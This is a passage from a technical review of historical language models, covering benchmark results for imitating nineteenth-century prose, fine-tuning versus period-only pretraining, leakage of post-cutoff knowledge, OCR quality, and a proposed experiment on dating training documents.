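The second method lets a model write its own answer, so it also works for commercial systems. On 520 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the answer with the real one without knowing which is which, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all those on generation, need finer grades. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with several real and false ones, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the wins and losses into a strength $\theta$ for each:

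$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Strengths are then converted into scores, set so that real answers average 90 out of 100. In one question, a US Army engineer in 1861 considers whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o answered that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further" and scored 16, probably because it was too sure which gun would win. Six human readers agreed with this scoring on 69% of the pairs of answers they judged, about as often as they agreed with one another (67%).

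Two DeBERTa models score the style of the answers. One is the date predictor mentioned earlier. The other was trained to tell real period passages from model-written imitations and is right 88% of the time on unseen text. On both scales, 100 means the answers are indistinguishable from real passages.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
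| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

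The 2025 finding that prompts can't shift a model's style is out of date. GPT-4o's answers sounded on average 79 years too modern, but GPT-6 Astra's were off by only four years. The newer models still score well below 90 on generation, partly because they exaggerate. Their Victorian characters say *thee* and *thou* where real Victorians wouldn't, and their female characters can be implausibly pious.

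#### Why the rankings reverse

Commercial models appear only in the second test, so most of the reversal comes from adding stronger competitors. But the order also reverses between two models included in both tests. On cloze questions, the instruction-tuned Talkie scored 37.4 and the large Qwen model 10.8 when the researchers compared probabilities. When the models had to write their answers, Talkie scored 6.3 and Qwen 19.1.

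Probability scoring rewards familiarity with period wording, so it penalises a preference for modern-sounding answers. To write an answer, a model must follow the instructions and the surrounding argument, which Talkie often failed to do.

A reasoning model can also draft an answer, notice that it sounds wrong and revise it. When the researchers paired reasoning models' own poor answers with real ones, the models picked the real answer 71% to 84% of the time. This supports the idea that they can criticise an imitation better than they can write one, though it doesn't prove that they criticise their drafts before answering.

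#### What happens when the frame is wrong

To test whether models use the frames, the researchers shuffled them among the questions and tested GPT-5.4. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, more than the 11-point gap they treat as significant. Its cloze and knowledge scores fell by 6 and 7 points. The ERWT and Italian experiments lacked this wrong-metadata control. The result is direct evidence that a strong model's answers depend on getting the right description.

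Shuffling the frames doesn't isolate the effect of the date, because it also changes the author, genre and nationality. The test also had no version without frames, so we can't tell how much a correct frame helps and how much a wrong one harms. Part of the drop in generation scores comes from the test's design, since a model that faithfully imitates the wrong source loses points.

#### What fine-tuning gained and cost

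The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 questions and answers from 160 period volumes. Its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 and its date score from 65.8 to 98.9. Its generation score rose by about 10 points, just short of statistical significance. But its knowledge score fell by 6 points, and its cloze score fell from 65.6 to 38.9, which is odd because the training examples included cloze questions.

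Training on so few examples seems to have taught the model to sound like period prose at the expense of following a passage's argument. *Chronologic* advises against giving the authenticity score much weight because fine-tuning can easily raise it. GPT-5.4, with no special training, beat the fine-tuned model by 14 points on generation and 51 on cloze.

### Imitating the past or measuring it

These results are a good argument against special training for anyone who wants plausible answers about the nineteenth century. Generation scores rose from 26 to 72 in the two years between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6, while fine-tuning GPT-4.1 added 10 points. A teacher or curator would do better to give a leading model a full description of the source than to fine-tune an older model.

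Research on how language and opinion changed needs a model whose probabilities match how often people wrote things. *Chronologic* gives the example of taking advice from a conduct book of 1910 and varying the frame to see when, and in which genres, that advice became likely. Suppose 70% of etiquette writers in some year recommended one rule and 30% the opposite. A model that always wrote the majority view would do very well in free generation, but it would assign the minority view zero probability. Users often can't see a commercial model's probabilities, and the forecasting results suggest that a prompt wouldn't keep later knowledge out of them.

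So the need is real, but it justifies training a special model only if that model gives good probabilities. The Brier scores suggest that none of the models tested does yet. Even a well-calibrated model would describe printed texts more than the people of the period. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that these models reproduce the surviving archives, which depend on who could write and what libraries kept, and that claims about whole populations need stronger support than claims about texts.

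Removing modern text does not tell a model which year it is either, so a model trained only on old text still needs a date. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) describes asking Talkie, a model whose training text runs to 1930, what year it was 100 times. The median answer was around 1860, and when asked about the American president, the model in one reply named Buchanan, who left office in 1861. The wording of a prompt could also pull its style towards the 1920s or back towards the eighteenth century.

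## Does training only on period text do better?

A library can adapt a modern model to old text by continuing its pretraining, or train a new model on old text alone. Continued pretraining takes less compute and starts from a fluent model, but that model keeps its modern tokenizer and much of what it learned from modern text. Training from scratch avoids both problems, but the model can learn only from the archive.

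### Early masked models

In *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021), Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues continued BERT's pretraining, which takes less compute than training from scratch. They trained on text from four periods in turn and saved a model after each, including the BERT 1850 and BERT 1900 used in the earlier test of dictionary senses. The later models had therefore also trained on the earlier books, and all of them used BERT's original tokenizer.

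*Adapting vs. Pre-Training Language Models for Historical Languages* (Manjavacas and Fonteyn, 2022) compared training from scratch with adapting an existing model, using the same 3.9 billion words of English from about 1450 to 1950. The from-scratch model, MacBERTh, did better than an adapted BERT at tagging parts of speech, distinguishing word senses, filling gaps and dating sentences. The exception was finding place names in newspapers, where the scores were close and Hosseini and colleagues' model scored slightly higher.

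Manjavacas and Fonteyn suspect that the adapted model did worse because of modern associations, or because its tokenizer splits old spellings into uninformative pieces. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Training a BERT from scratch with the modern tokenizer would help tell them apart.

*hmBERT* (Schweter, März and colleagues, 2022) trained a model from scratch on old text in five languages, with its own tokenizer and a filter for badly scanned pages. The model beat the best earlier system at finding names in newspapers by 2 to 3 F1 points in French, Finnish and Swedish, but lost by 1.6 in German. The earlier systems differed in design as well as training text, so this is weaker evidence for training from scratch than MacBERTh's results. The specialist model's lead on the Dutch East India Company's archives is also evidence for training from scratch.

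### Five small models against a large one

In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) divided English books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, into five periods between 1750 and 1940 and took only 10 million tokens from each. For each period, they trained a small left-to-right model from scratch and also adapted Llama 3, a modern model.

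| | Trained from scratch | Adapted Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 345 million | 8 billion |
| Training time per period, one graphics processor | About 4.4 hours | About 8 hours |
| Grammar test | 70–74% | 81–84% |

The grammar test checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. The small models are clearly less fluent, but each predicted text from its own period best and did steadily worse on text from further away in either direction. The adapted models had lower perplexity overall, but those for the later periods had a much smaller advantage on text from their own period.

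Fittschen and colleagues also tested for leakage, which here means knowledge from after a model's period. They used quotations from the *Oxford English Dictionary* that end, or nearly end, with the word being illustrated. The model sees the quotation up to that word, and it passes if the word is among its 100 most probable guesses. The dictionary gives the year each sense first appeared, so they could calculate

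$$\text{normalised leakage} = \frac{\text{share passed, senses newer than the model's period}}{\text{share passed, older senses}}$$

The division is needed because a stronger model guesses more words of every kind. Even after this correction, the adapted models leaked more. One quotation, about the police towing a car to a "car pound", illustrates a sense from 1970. The adapted model for 1750–1820 ranked *pound* first, while the small models for that period did not rank it in their top 100.

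A model can predict a word correctly without leakage. The small models for 1750–1820 also predicted *silver* in a sentence about winning "three gold and a silver", a use from 1960, presumably because *gold* was nearby. A much larger period-only model might predict *pound* too, since the word already meant an enclosure for stray animals.

The difference in size makes the main comparison hard to interpret, but Fittschen and colleagues also ran a fairer one. They adapted a modern model of the same small size to each period, and it did worse than the from-scratch models and leaked more. This is decent evidence for starting from scratch when the archive and the model are both small. However, they adapted the modern model by training only a small set of added weights, and continued pretraining of the whole model might have removed more of the modern text's influence.

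The boundaries between periods are also less precise than they appear. The publication years came from Llama 3.3, which was within ten years only 81% of the time in a test on books with known dates.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) apply the same approach on a much larger scale. They trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation.

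On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, and the largest remaining difference was in knowledge. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor OCR and the archive's range of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

Models trained on ordinary OCR text had only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions of the same old texts, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If efficiency here refers to computation, a model would need about 3.3 times as much training on raw OCR to reach the same scores as with human transcriptions, and about 1.5 times as much after cleaning. Period-only models are therefore weak partly because of OCR errors, which better transcription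 could fix.

The standard tests also use modern English, which puts talkie at a disadvantage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from Harvard Library's digitised books. They then took HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage from four options. They kept the questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

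| Model | Parameters | Original test | Timeless subjects | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 1.6 billion | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Changing the subjects made almost no difference, but changing the style lowered the modern models' scores by 7 to 12 points and slightly raised those of the period-only models. Talkie then scored nearly as high as Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was still slightly ahead, even though it has less than a third of talkie's parameters and the prose was written to suit talkie. A modern model wrote that prose as an imitation, so genuine old passages might give a different result.

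### How later text gets in

A period-only model is useful for studying the past only if later text stays out of its training data, which is difficult to ensure. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing phrases that revealed a later date, but talkie still reproduces some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports similar problems with a Polish collection meant to end in 1918, as does *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) with a classical Chinese collection meant to end in 1840.

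| Cause | Example | Project |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue dates a serial by its first volume | The *Journal of the House of Representatives*, begun in 1789, is the likely source of an answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | TypewriterLM, early version |
| A library classifies a translation by the original work | Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s | Wieszcz-XIX |
| A modern editor adds notes to an old book | A Chinese medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor | Lüshi-1840 |
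| A program mistakes a name for a date | The works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, assigned to the Liang dynasty (502–557) | Lüshi-1840, first attempt |
| An image-reading model makes up text | Modern facts inserted into old pages | Talkie |

Liu's first attempt went badly because the collection had no publication dates. Liu dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. The resulting training text included very little from after 1644, but it contained thousands of mentions of late nineteenth-century emperors' reigns. When Liu gave the trained model a list of reigns up to the one current in 1840, its top prediction was the first character of the next reign's name. For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted 9,643 books by date, mainly from their titles, catalogue categories and opening characters, and Liu used cleaning rules to delete suspicious paragraphs from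 the books that remained.

Searching for later words and dates helps, but it also flags genuine period text. Kocur found *telefon* in more than 70,000 documents, because telephones were common well before 1918. *Stalin* was a surname in the press of 1914. The year 1989 in an encyclopedia was a misread 1289, and 1968 was the correct end date of a loan from 1908. Kocur's final rules removed about 2.5% of the text, including duplicates, and cut the number of documents mentioning Hitler from 331 to zero.

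A count of zero shows only that the rules deleted the words they targeted. Liu searched the cleaned Chinese books for later text using signs that the rules hadn't covered, and found more, including at least four whole books that probably date from after 1840. Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish text still dates from after the cutoff.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influences out by accepting an answer only if its words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words such as *the* and *this*.

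### Does the model's knowledge stop at the cutoff?

Luo and colleagues tested several period-only models on 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700–2025. They gave each model a short description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether the answer added anything correct to the description. The last column below applies Fittschen and colleagues' correction to these results. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on pre-1900 text.

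| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Talkie's higher leakage therefore seems to reflect its better overall recall. The figures after the cutoff represent only about nine, seven, and two or three events, so the differences between models mean little. The test also misses some leakage, because a model can fail to recall facts that were in its training text, as talkie's gaps before 1931 show.

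They also measured each model's surprisal on the descriptions, and it rose around each cutoff. But the scored text included the year of the event, so some of the rise may come from years such as 1950 being rare in old books, rather than from missing knowledge of the events.

Liu's test avoids this problem by using Chinese court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, which describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911. If $h$ is the average number of bits a model needs per character, the test compares Lüshi-1840 with a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B:

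$$\frac{h_{\text{Lüshi}}/h_{\text{Qwen}}\ \text{for events after 1840}}{h_{\text{Lüshi}}/h_{\text{Qwen}}\ \text{for events up to 1820}} = \frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38$$

Relative to earlier events, later events were 38% harder for Lüshi-1840 than for Qwen, a ratio of 1.38. Other modern models had ratios of about 1.00. But some models trained mostly on older text, without an 1840 cutoff, had ratios between 1.09 and 1.20, so a high ratio doesn't prove that a model has a particular cutoff.

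A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Liu trained one smaller model on the same books and another on those books plus later court records and other books, which added only 2.7% more text. The ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models began to differ on events of the 1820s, not the 1840s, because the court chronicles for 1821–1850 were not compiled until 1856. Historical accounts often appear decades after the events, so a model with a cutoff of 1840 may have little information about the 1830s.

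### What smaller archives allow

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Kocur's Polish collection has about 3.1 billion words, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and Kocur trained three models on it for about $104 in total. The table compares the largest with two modern Polish models, in bits per byte of unseen text (lower is better):

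| Model | Parameters | Scanned text, original spelling | Transcribed literature, modernised spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX | 349 million | 1.150 | 1.091 |
| Bielik | 1.6 billion | 1.577 | 1.109 |
| papuGaPT2 | 124 million | 2.138 | 1.616 |

On the scanned text, the period-only model needed 27% fewer bits than Bielik, which is more than four times its size. On the transcribed literature, the advantage was under 2%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from old spelling, scanning errors and the subjects and phrasing of the press. Bielik may have trained on some of the same literature, which is free online, so the comparison may be skewed. Still, the pattern matches Beelen and van Strien's newspaper models, whose large improvement in perplexity probably came in good part from learning about the scans.

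Kocur's audit of the OCR shows that an average error rate can be misleading. An automatic search for signs of corruption, such as digits inside words, flagged only 1.57% of words. Kocur then tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine could not be corrected because the software had interleaved neighbouring columns or cut sentences off. With only 20 passages, the true share of unusable text could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The character error rate may also be too low, since Kocur corrected the passages from context without seeing the original pages.

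Lüshi-1840 has 983 million parameters and took 21 hours to train on one graphics processor. Its training data was 1.28 billion characters of already transcribed text, so OCR was less of an issue. On histories of events up to 1820, it needed 7% fewer bits per character than Qwen2.5-7B, a model seven times its size, after Liu converted the test text to the punctuation and character forms of Lüshi's training data. Without the conversion, Lüshi needed 1.5% more than Qwen.

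A test of factual knowledge gave a clearer result. Educated people in imperial China had a second name, called a courtesy name, and Liu asked the models to pick the right one from four:

| People | Lüshi-1840 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Died before 1800 | 82% | 73% |
| Born 1840 or later | 35% | 66% |

The small model can thus beat a much larger one on facts that its archive covers well. But it scored 34.1% on a broader test of ancient Chinese with questions written in modern Chinese, below the 38.3% scored by a modern model with 1.5 billion parameters.

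### Does a cutoff replace a date?

A cutoff removes later periods from the average that an undated passage produces, but leaves all the earlier ones. For a cutoff at year $c$, the earlier formula becomes

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{m\le c} p(m\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,m)$$

Suppose a model has trained on equal amounts of British text from every year between 1800 and 1913. Victoria reigned for about 56% of that time, and kings for the rest. With no other clues, the model should therefore give *her* a 56% probability before *Majesty*, and *his* 44%. That leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as a coin toss, and giving the model the year would remove nearly all of it.

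The existing models seem to mix periods. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define some words, it described a *coach* as drawn by two horses but a *train* as drawn by a locomotive. It gave only the old sense of *stamp*, the act of stamping. Each answer is right for some part of 1700–1913, but the user can't tell which.

Res Obscura found that talkie usually placed itself around 1860, despite its 1930 cutoff. Even when *Chronologic* described the source to imitate, the estimated dates of talkie's answers were off by an average of 30 years for the base version and 13 for the instruction-tuned one. The year implied by a model's verb tenses also depends on more than the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that this year shifted between stages of OLMo2's pretraining as the mix of text changed.

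None of these projects describes putting a date in front of each training document. TypewriterLM adds only start and end markers to each document. The training text still contains printed dates, but cleaning removes some of them. Kocur's filter for garbled lines deleted about half the digits in the scanned text, and Luo and colleagues removed publishers' details from title pages, where the year often appears.

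Fittschen and colleagues trained a separate model for each period. This is a rough substitute for giving a single model the date, because the user chooses the period by choosing the model. But five models allow a choice of only five periods, and each has to learn the whole language from its own period's text.

Knowing which publication a text came from can also be more useful than knowing its date. Kocur looked at two competing spellings of a common Polish word ending, *-cja* and *-cya*. In Lwów, one newspaper used *-cja* 5% of the time and another 98%, so the newspaper predicts the spelling far better than the year does. Telling the two modern Polish models that a text came from a 1905 newspaper in the old spelling barely changed what they wrote, but showing them four passages in that spelling reduced *-cja* from 96% or more to 45% for Bielik and 77% for papuGaPT2.

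Combining a cutoff with a date would show whether they do different jobs. The simplest experiment needs four models of the same size, all tested on unseen old text with known dates:

| Training | No year in front | Year in front |
|---|---|---|
| Modern text, then the archive | A | B |
| The archive only | C | D |

If adding the year helps much more in the first row than in the second, it mainly suppresses modern language, and a cutoff could largely replace it. If the year helps about equally in both rows, it must also help the model tell 1840 text from 1920 text. Comparing B with C would show whether a library can get most of the benefit of a period-only model by adapting a modern one with dates. That comparison should include the leakage tests, since B could predict old text well and still use later knowledge.

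A small-scale test would cost about $1,340, plus the initial modern pretraining. This assumes training each of the four versions five times at about $67 per run, which is what Kocur's largest model cost to train.

Getting the dates right may be the harder part. If a catalogue dates a 1905 volume of a serial to 1882, when the serial began, the mistake does no harm in a collection that ends in 1913. But if each text starts with its year, the same mistake would teach the model that people wrote in 1882 as they did in 1905. Most of Lüshi's books have no year, so a Chinese version of the experiment would have to use dynasties or reigns instead.
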